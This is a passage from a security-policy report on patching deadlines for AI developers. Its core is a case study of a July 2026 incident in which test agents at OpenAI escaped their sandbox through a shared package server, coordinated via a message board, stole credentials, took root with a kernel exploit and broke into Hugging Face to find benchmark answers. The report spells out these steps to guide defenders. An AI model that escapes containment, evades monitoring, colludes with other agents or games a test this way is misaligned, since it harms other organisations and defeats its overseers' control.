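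KEV records attacks that have already happened, sometimes long afterwards. The security company Sysdig saw an attacker using a Langflow flaw on 25 June 2026, and CISA listed the flaw 12 days later. The attacker wanted the passwords and keys stored in Langflow, including those for language models. Oracle fixed a flaw in its WebLogic software in January 2026, and attackers were using it that month. CISA listed it on 24 August, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Oracle WebLogic bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities*.

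The table reduces the harm from this delay, because an unlisted flaw still has a three-day deadline if the system is exposed and attackers can automate an attack that gives them total control. But an agency may patch in January, assume it is safe, and look for intruders only when the flaw is listed in August. An AI developer could start a search whenever its suppliers or security researchers report attacks, without waiting for CISA to list the flaw.

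Thorsten Rosendahl of the security research group Cisco Talos wants organisations to consider EPSS scores as well (Help Net Security, *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*). They could do this simply by treating any flaw with an EPSS score above, say, 10% as if it were already in KEV. An internal flaw that attackers can automate and that gives total control would then be due in three days instead of 60. This would create more urgent work on flaws that nobody ends up attacking. EPSS also missed more than half of the flaws that later entered KEV in Martinuz and Ceravolo's tests, so organisations should use it only to shorten deadlines.

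Another weakness is that the table treats each flaw separately. The LiteLLM flaw that CISA listed in June lets anyone with a valid key run commands on the gateway, even if the key carries few privileges. Needing a key makes the attack harder to automate. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that a second flaw, in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, removes the need for a key. In September CISA added flaws in both LiteLLM and Starlette to KEV, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). A company that finds two such flaws on the same machine should answer the four questions for the two together.

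### Applying the table inside an AI developer's network

CISA deliberately treats patching internal systems as less urgent. It argues that attackers already inside a network mostly don't need flaws in products, because they use "exploitable configurations and valid credentials" instead. Patching does little against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. CISA recommends safer settings, dividing the network into separate parts, and login methods that resist phishing.

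This is a good argument for an ordinary office network. It is also compatible with Verizon's finding that exploited flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for a breach to begin, at about 31%. Attackers can use a flaw to get in and passwords to move around afterwards, and an agency with limited staff gains most by patching the systems attackers would reach first.

An AI developer has less reason to rely on the directive. Intruders prefer to use passwords partly because finding a new flaw and writing an exploit used to be slow and expensive. OpenAI's model did both for the Linux kernel at about $1,280 per flaw. A developer also runs agents with similar abilities inside its own network, and in July 2026 AI agents exploited flaws from inside a network in a real intrusion. RAND's guidelines are also stricter here, giving 21 days for updates to production systems at SL2,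 while the directive allows 60 days or longer for an unlisted flaw on an internal server.

The simplest change is to broaden the first question so that a system counts as exposed if anything the developer doesn't trust can reach it, including an agent under test or an unreviewed container. The deadline for fixing the NVIDIA toolkit flaw then moves from the next upgrade to 14 days, or to three days if the developer also assumes that a capable agent can automate the attack. Moving untrusted jobs to separate machines would restore the longer deadline for the rest of the cluster, which gives engineers a practical reason to do it.

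The table also leaves out the value of the system. In the earlier worked example, the expected loss was $0.80 for the isolated test machine and $12 million for the gateway to stored weights. Both machines are internal, and neither flaw is in KEV. If attackers can automate both attacks, the table allows 60 days for each machine. Adding an EPSS threshold of 10% would separate them, but only because attackers elsewhere happen to be interested in the gateway's flaw.

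CISA's more general decision tree asks about the effect on an organisation's mission. CISA may have left this question out of the directive because more than a hundred agencies would answer it differently, and it could not easily check their answers. A single company doesn't have that problem. It could ask whether a system holds model weights or has credentials that lead to them. If so, it could move the deadline up one step, from the next upgrade to 60 days, from 60 days to 14, or from 14 days to three. This works only if the company is strict about which systems qualify. If every system in a research cluster can reach the weights, they would all get shorter deadlines, and the better fix is to remove most of that access.

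Flaws in a developer's own code can never enter KEV, so under the unmodified table the deadline for fixing such a flaw on an internal system would never be shorter than 60 days. The developer has to answer the questions itself and needs its own equivalent of a KEV listing. An agent's use of the flaw during a test would be sufficient evidence for a listing, as would an unexplained entry in the logs of a server that holds model weights.

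## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

CISA's directive gives internal systems longer patching deadlines because it assumes that untrusted people are mostly outside the organisation. In July 2026, however, the attackers were AI agents that started inside OpenAI, which was testing them. They broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were taking a test of hacking skill and went looking for the answers.

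Both companies published dated accounts of what their staff saw and did, which makes the incident an unusually good case for studying how reasonable people handle weaknesses before they know the consequences.

### A test environment with one shared server

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a vulnerability and write a working exploit. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking work, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

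The agents worked in containers with no direct internet access. To install software packages, they could reach an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory, which keeps copies of public packages. That server could fetch packages from the internet, so the agents' isolation depended on it doing nothing but fetching packages.

Many research workloads logged in to the server with the same credentials, which allowed them to upload files as well as download packages, even though installing packages doesn't require upload access. The agents used this excess permission to leave notes for each other without an exploit. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Willison.

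The test environment contained agents that were capable attackers with their safeguards switched off, and its network led to other people's systems. An assessor who followed NIST's method would have to rate the agents' capability as high and count harm to outsiders in the impact. By the usual measures, a test environment is a minor asset because it serves no customers and engineers can rebuild it.

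The assessor would also have to judge how likely the agents were to attack anything outside the test. The ExploitGym paper says that some of the benchmark's tasks may be impossible, and 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations have not been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have been an easy way to lower the risk, though OpenAI would have lost any tasks that a stronger model could solve.

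### Warnings in May and June

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the package server, using a flaw that let them make the server send requests on their behalf (server-side request forgery). Around the same time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and cases of disallowed internet access.

Standard practice is to treat a hole in a network boundary as a vulnerability even if it has done no harm yet, and to give an owner a deadline for closing it. If OpenAI had counted its agents as untrusted and their use of the flaw as known exploitation, CISA's table would have allowed at most 14 days to fix it. But agents were still forging requests through the server in June, and on 12 June they reached one of its internal interfaces.

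The May observation probably looked less serious to the team at the time than it does now. Agents had been writing files to the package server since 20 April. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated project used Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had left in public to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no connection between that relay and the July intrusion. Still, by the end of May its agents had exchanged messages through the package server, used it to reach the internet, and logged in to Hugging Face as other people.

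On 26 June agents exploited a flaw in how the server renewed login tokens and gained administrator access to it. The next day a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a check of machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a way to reach other systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

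Their decision is understandable. A test of hacking ability sets off hacking alarms, and staff who trace an alarm to such a test are usually right to dismiss it. But human testers agree in advance which machines they may attack, and going beyond that list is a good reason to halt the test while someone checks. The responders knew that programs meant to stay in their containers were scanning a network, and a pause would have meant losing some computing time.

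A look at the server's list of users when the alert came would probably have revealed the break-in, because the agents had created two administrator accounts the evening before. They did not run their own code on the server until 29 June, two days after the alert.

### A quick repair and a quick restart

OpenAI discovered the compromise because the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user, unauthorised plugins and changed settings. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

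A rebuilt server was online about five and a half hours after OpenAI opened a security incident. New research workloads no longer received the shared credentials, and the rebuilt server blocked the vulnerable token functions and some kinds of request. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog on 6 July.

This was fast and mostly sound. But when an attacker has had administrator rights for more than a week, standard practice is also to work out everything the attacker did and could reach, and to assume that every secret on the machine was stolen. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate the message board or its significance. The on-call responders had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen signs of it in May, but this information hadn't reached those leaders.

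OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The argument for resuming was that engineers had found the flaw, blocked it and told the software's maker. However, the agents had just shown that they could find unknown flaws in this product, so blocking the known one was weak evidence that the server was secure. A safer restart would have removed the route, for example by loading the necessary packages onto a server with no outside connection, though some tests would then have lacked a package they needed. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory, and it later removed the product from that environment.

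At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking site using another unknown flaw, separate from the one OpenAI had reported. The repaired barrier had lasted about a day at most.

Anonymous access to the server may have helped them. JFrog's release notes, quoted by The Hacker News, warn that several of the flaws it has since fixed could be combined into a critical attack if the server allowed anonymous access, which is off by default. OpenAI mentions parts of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in, so anonymous access was probably on. Removing shared credentials does much less to protect a server that also lets people in without credentials.

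Patching couldn't have protected against the zero-day, but limits on the server's connections could have. A package server needs to contact only a short list of package sources, so a separate firewall could have blocked all other connections and raised an alarm when the server contacted a bug tracker. OpenAI had several barriers, including outbound controls. On 9 July, these controls stopped an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly. The agent then went through the package server, which offered a way around the barriers.

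### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI discovered the new route on 19 July, eleven days after agents began to use it. By then, agents had attacked Hugging Face, and others were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this internal activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the activity triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover the route.

One of the weaknesses they used was CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) lists a publication date of 4 July and a CVSS score of 7.8. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reports that a researcher submitted a proof of concept the same day. Fifteen days later, the machine running the package server was still vulnerable, and agents adapted the public exploit to take it over.

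A company following RAND's 21-day deadline for SL2 could have been in the same position. Under the seven-day deadline for SL3, it would have patched by 11 July if its Linux supplier had a fix ready. OpenAI had reason to patch quickly because its own measurements showed that the agents it ran on these machines could write exploits.

Agents in a separate run found a signing key in the server's cache. Earlier agents had stolen the key on 13 July and left it there with the code for using it. The new agents used it to gain administrator access again without having to find a flaw. A stolen key works until someone replaces it, and an organisation that doesn't know about the theft has little reason to do so.

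The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage for passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. At 15:59 they gained full control of the host machine through the kernel flaw. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Much of the damage inside OpenAI therefore happened in the five and a half hours after the alert, while people investigated. Standard practice allows responders to isolate a system before investigating, which is much easier to justify for a test than for a service that customers are using.

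### How the agents got into Hugging Face

The agents had worked out that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's solutions. They first took over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. Modal's own platform was not compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 10 July the agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens, all of which allowed uploads, in a public dataset.

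The software that automatically processes datasets uploaded to Hugging Face had two flaws. One let anyone who uploaded a malicious dataset read files on the processing machine. The other was a template injection, in which software runs text from a data file as code. The agents used the file-reading flaw early on 11 July and ran their first command on a production machine that afternoon.

In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that pipelines like this get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as routine infrastructure. The same could easily happen at an AI developer, which also processes large amounts of other people's data on its own machines.

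Most of the later steps used passwords and permissions. Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages groups of containers, called pods, across a cluster of machines.

| Weakness | What it gave the agents | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tokens left in public | The ability to upload malicious datasets | Advice to users to replace their tokens |
| Two flaws in dataset processing | Files from the processing machines, then the ability to run commands on them | Closed the vulnerable code paths |
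| Secrets stored in the processing environment | Logins for an internal database and other services | Replaced the credentials |
| Cloud credentials available from inside a pod | The machine's own identity in the cloud | Restricted access to them |
| A storage component allowed to create pods anywhere, and no rule against highly privileged pods | Full control of a host machine | Stricter rules on which pods may start |

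Dark Perimeter, a podcast on security breaches, points out that creating a privileged pod is a documented feature of Kubernetes and has no CVE. A scanner that looks for known flaws would not have reported it. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* describes a database password that never expired. The agents were logged in to that database six minutes after they took full control of the machine.

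OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from a single processing machine to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. Even so, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions, according to Hugging Face's timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found no changes to public models or datasets.

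Hugging Face could have broken this attack chain without fixing either flaw in its code. If the processing machines had held no long-lived secrets and had no privileges over the rest of the cluster, an attacker who took one over could have done little more than read datasets. A platform can also search uploads for its own tokens that have been left in public and revoke them, which is more reliable than asking users to be careful.

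### Detection and recovery at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner than OpenAI did. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts security signals and connects related ones.

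Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. An attacker with so many failures should be easier to notice than a careful person who makes ten attempts, provided that a person or an automated system checks the logs.

Alerts also need someone to answer them. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's three main alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also came at weekends. Agents work at the same pace all week, so a company that tests them around the clock needs someone with the authority to stop a test available at all times.

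Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. This was the right order because the attack relied heavily on stolen credentials. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run itself, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

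At first, neither company knew that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised where the attack had come from (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

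### The flaws under CISA's four questions

The answers below show how a security team might have ranked the package-server and kernel flaws with CISA's table, had it known about them in July. The agents reached the package server over a private network, so it did not count as exposed under CERT/CC's definition. None of the flaws was in the KEV catalogue at the time. The answers on automation and control are this report's judgements, not CISA's. They are based on the assumption that attackers can't automate the attacks, because each requires some access first.

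| | Token flaw in Artifactory (CVE-2026-65616) | Image-cache flaw in Artifactory (CVE-2026-66384) | Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to a public network | No | No | No |
| In KEV in July | No | No | No |
| Control gained | Total | Partial | Total |
| Deadline | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |
| Deadline if agents make a system exposed | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days |
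| Deadline if agents can also automate the attack | 3 days | 14 days | 3 days |

The fixes for all three flaws could have waited for the next major upgrade. Waiting is reasonable if the attackers are on the internet, because none of these flaws would be much use to them.

Changing the answer on exposure greatly changes the deadline for patching the kernel flaw. OpenAI would have had 14 days from the flaw's publication on 4 July, so it would have had to patch by 18 July, the day before agents exploited the flaw. If OpenAI had also assumed that its agents could automate the attack, the deadline would have been 7 July.

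Other public signals were no more helpful. WatchStack's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) shows an EPSS estimate of 0.26% for the kernel flaw before its KEV listing. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 27 August, more than five weeks after the agents used it, and set a remediation deadline of 30 August, according to Knox Systems' *Knox CVE Database* (2026). CISA listed the image-cache flaw at about the same time, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026). JFrog rates that flaw as only medium severity, but agents had used it to replace a trusted container image with their own. OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran the replacement.

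The table's deadlines for the Artifactory flaws are hypothetical, because nobody could look up a flaw that was still secret. According to Hacktron, JFrog released version 7.146.27, which fixes the token flaw, on 15 July. That was nine days after OpenAI's report, which is quick. JFrog published the CVE on 27 July. Until then, a scanner would not have flagged the flaw for other companies that ran their own copies of Artifactory.

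JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and states that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. It doesn't specify which event it means, and this isn't obvious from OpenAI's dates. Fast repair matters for a flaw like the one in the kernel, which had a public exploit, but it would not have protected the package server, where agents found a new way out within about a day of the restart.

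A security team can't tell from the number of CVEs whether a product with few published flaws is safe or whether nobody capable has looked for them. JFrog's list of security advisories contains 43 Artifactory flaws published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with one in the almost two years before that. Most of the 43 had presumably been in the product all along.

### Weaknesses that add up to an attack path

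OpenAI concludes that agents can combine several small weaknesses into an attack path that a security team could easily miss if it rated each one separately. The weaknesses in this intrusion show how. Credentials that let an agent upload files to a package server look like a minor oversight. The server's internet connection was intentional. A token that a stranger left in a public dataset wouldn't appear in OpenAI's inventory, because it belongs to someone else and opens another company's systems. A team that rated these one at a time would have been right to call each a low risk, but would have missed the route from a test container to Hugging Face.

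The message board made long paths much easier to complete. In an invented example, a path has three steps, and any single attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who gets one attempt at each step has a 0.1% chance of finishing. Now suppose that many agents share their results, so that a step needs to succeed only once and the group can try each one 50 times:

chance of completing one step = 1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

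chance of completing all three = 0.995^3 ≈ 98.5%

Real attempts aren't independent, because agents built on the same model tend to try the same things, so the true figure would be lower. But when an assessor multiplies small probabilities to show that a long chain is unlikely, they are assuming that the attacker tries only once.

A better method is to start from the untrusted program, list everything it can reach, and then list everything those systems can reach. At OpenAI this would have led from the agent to the package server to the internet in two steps, and an engineer could have traced that route without knowing of any flaw in Artifactory. The method also shows where to restrict access. Every agent's route out through Artifactory passed through the same server, so limiting that server's connections would have blocked many paths at once, including those that depended on flaws nobody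 had found.

A large cluster has far too many attack paths to map by hand, and engineers can create new ones whenever they change a permission. OpenAI now has AI models search its systems for these paths, including configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. A company that does this needs to guard the results well, because a list of working attack paths would be very useful to an intruder.

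### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI made its first repairs in a hurry. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound network access for research containers and required them all to run inside small virtual machines. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

The longer-term plan assumes that attackers will sometimes take over a workload, a service or a whole machine, and is designed to contain the damage there. It relies on independent layers of defence, much as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. The table shows OpenAI's progress when it published its report in August.

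| Repair | Stage in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines around high-risk or untrusted code | Required |
| Separate network barriers around each sandbox and around the cluster | Described as protecting high-risk workloads |
| Outbound traffic only to approved destinations | Being introduced across research clusters |
| Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services | Under way, with Artifactory gone from the research containers |
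| Continuous attacks on its own systems by AI agents | First tests by existing security teams, automation in development |
| A tool to halt evaluations anywhere in the company | In development |

OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that stores copies of web content for specific tasks. This repair deals most directly with what went wrong, but it leaves a shared service between the agents and the internet. In May, agents used a similar web cache to write to Hugging Face, so OpenAI needs to test the new service on the assumption that agents will try to exploit it.

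Regular testing matters because a barrier that works today may fail after an unrelated change. OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes over a few days can together open a gap. An hourly automated test that tries to reach a forbidden address from inside a sandbox would detect such a gap whatever its cause. This test would have caught the open route on 8 July only if it had tried to go through the package server, so tests have to cover indirect routes too.

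OpenAI also uses AI to sort almost all its security alerts before human analysts see them, and some alerts now trigger limited automatic responses. This should help the company handle the volume of alerts. It would not have corrected the decision of 27 June, when people correctly identified the cause of the alert but underestimated its significance.

Changing the burden of proof could help more there. When OpenAI's monitoring of its models raises a severe alert, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the same rule had applied to the port sweep, responders would have had to pause the evaluation, because the sweep was real and they could not have shown otherwise.

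OpenAI has not published results showing how well the new barriers work. Useful results would include the share of simulated escapes that the barriers stop, the time it takes to halt an evaluation after an alert, and the number of services that untrusted code can still reach.

### What outside experts dispute

Some security specialists object to treating the incident as a story about AI. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls it a major failure of security operations. Horatau argues that letting every agent reach a shared component with network access was bad design. The makers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes assume that attackers will eventually break out, so they add further barriers. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* similarly argues that none of the methods used would have surprised a professional tester in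 2015. InfoQ (2026) reports that more cynical commentators wondered whether talk of "rogue AI" was partly marketing.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research think stronger controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The researchers had spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

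Horatau has the better case about this incident. Restricting the package server's connections is an ordinary precaution that would probably have kept the agents off the internet. But the agents found several unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product within weeks, which few companies' threat models allowed for in a test environment. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This fits the evidence from both companies, where old weaknesses became urgent because the agents were trying all of them at once.

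It is less clear how soon criminals could do the same. OpenAI calls such attacks a credible near-term threat. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost $9 million, close to the limit RAND assumes for a leading state-sponsored group. The tests themselves may have used much of that computing, so a deliberate attack could cost far less.

The independent evidence is also incomplete because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Almost everything outsiders know about the observation in May, the decision in June not to stop the evaluation and the repair of 5 and 6 July therefore comes from OpenAI.

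## What the law now requires of AI developers' security

OpenAI decided for itself how much to publish about the July intrusion. Developers of advanced AI have some legal duties to describe their security and report incidents, and they will have more when two US state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules give some detail on protecting model weights. California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish their own security practices and follow them.

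### The EU's Security Goal

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can comply by following a Code of Practice, whose security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must comply with the Act another way.

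Each signatory must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. At a minimum, the goal must cover insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. RAND describes its OC3 attackers in almost the same terms, so the minimum roughly corresponds to SL3. The code doesn't require any RAND level by name, but it mentions RAND's 2024 report as an example of guidance that developers can compare their protections against.

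The minimum set of attackers does not include states. A signatory must add any others it expects, given the capabilities its models have now and may soon have, but it decides for itself which to add. The definition of insiders is very broad and includes senior managers, spies who get themselves hired, and models that copy out their own weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not fit this definition well because it excludes employees with lasting access to the weights.

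The code also lists measures. Among other things, signatories agree to:

- keep a register of every device and place that stores unreleased weights
- encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- check at least every six months which people and programs may use them
- limit how much data can leave through interfaces to the weights
- put sandboxes around models so that they can't copy themselves out
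- attack their own systems frequently to find gaps

The register should help prevent theft of a forgotten copy from a badly protected server, which is one of the attack vectors RAND lists. On patching, the code asks only for "regular software updates and patch management". A company that patched its weight servers every three months could call that regular. But it would struggle to show that it met its Security Goal, because a group with €1 million can easily exploit a flaw that has been public for weeks.

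Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and may phase measures in as their models improve. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but its server still needs patching if it shares a network with servers that hold more capable models.

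The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Little is public about how it has used these powers. Its AI Office receives each signatory's report on its models and their security, normally unredacted, while the public gets at most a summary. When the code came out, the experts who had chaired its drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Checking a Security Goal properly means judging whether the protections would stop the named attackers, which takes security specialists as well as lawyers.

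### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. Under California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, and the company may redact details for security reasons. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same topics but requires the description to be "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence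 Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows California's wording.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
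| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

In all three states, the attorney general can also seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to patch critical flaws on servers that store model weights within seven days risks a penalty if it takes eight, while one that promises to patch them "promptly" faces much less risk. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

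The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these penalties don't apply to them.

Illinois has the strongest check, an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from the other two laws. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

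However, the audit covers only compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, so a company that follows a weak security plan could pass. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, but the law doesn't mention expertise in computer security or require a test attack.

New York's new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could require more than the law does now. It may also pass incident reports to other authorities, including the attorney general, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The firm argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice. This seems right for published frameworks, since a developer would gain little from writing a different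 one for each state.

### Thefts that a developer need not report to the states

All three laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
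- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model, for example, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Stealing model weights is therefore not a reportable incident if nobody is hurt. This narrow definition spares regulators many minor reports, but a warning is most useful before anyone has used the stolen weights to do harm. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also includes weight thefts resulting in property damage or loss. That definition affects which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, but doesn't add to what the company must report.

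It is doubtful whether the July intrusion was reportable in California. There is no sign that it injured anyone or did $1 billion of damage. The agents got around OpenAI's controls during a hacking test, but whether they deceived OpenAI is debatable. The EU code is much clearer. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model led to, including a cyberattack. A signatory that learned on 20 July that its agents had broken into another company would have had until 25 July to report it.

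### Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must report severe incidents and any product flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that this duty began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

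The duty covers products sold before the Act's other rules apply, according to Jones Day (2026). The time limit runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a news story can be enough to establish awareness.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, under which the Act covers software that users install but usually not software that they only reach remotely. The Act therefore probably covers an AI developer's phone app, or a coding tool that runs on the user's computer, but probably not a chatbot in a web browser.

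The Act can also cover the servers behind an app. OSADL (2025), an association for open-source software in industry, quotes a passage of the Act that covers a service if the manufacturer developed it and the manufacturer's mobile app needs it to work. A chat app can do very little without its model, so the inference servers that hold the weights may fall within the Act. The guidance excludes systems for a manufacturer's own operations, such as the pipelines that build its software, and this probably excludes training clusters too. The Commission has left the overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance.

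AI developers are also likely to benefit from the Act as customers. JFrog publicly disclosed the token flaw in Artifactory three weeks after OpenAI reported it. If this had happened after 11 September, JFrog would probably have had to warn the authorities within a day of OpenAI's report, provided the authorities accepted an AI agent's attack as active exploitation.

Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess their products' risks against the law's requirements, and cannot rely on their own risk tolerance or the cost of a fix. This is stricter than NIST's approach, which lets an organisation accept a residual risk.

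### One intrusion under five sets of rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer finds that an intruder used an unpatched flaw to reach a server and copied a model's weights. Nobody has been hurt. The developer has signed the EU code and operates in all three states.

| Rules | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 6 March |
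| Cyber Resilience Act, if the server runs the model behind an installed app | National response team and ENISA | 9 a.m. on 2 March, with a full notification by 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nobody | None |

If the theft later led to an injury, New York and Illinois would require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Other laws may add duties, for example if the server also held personal data.

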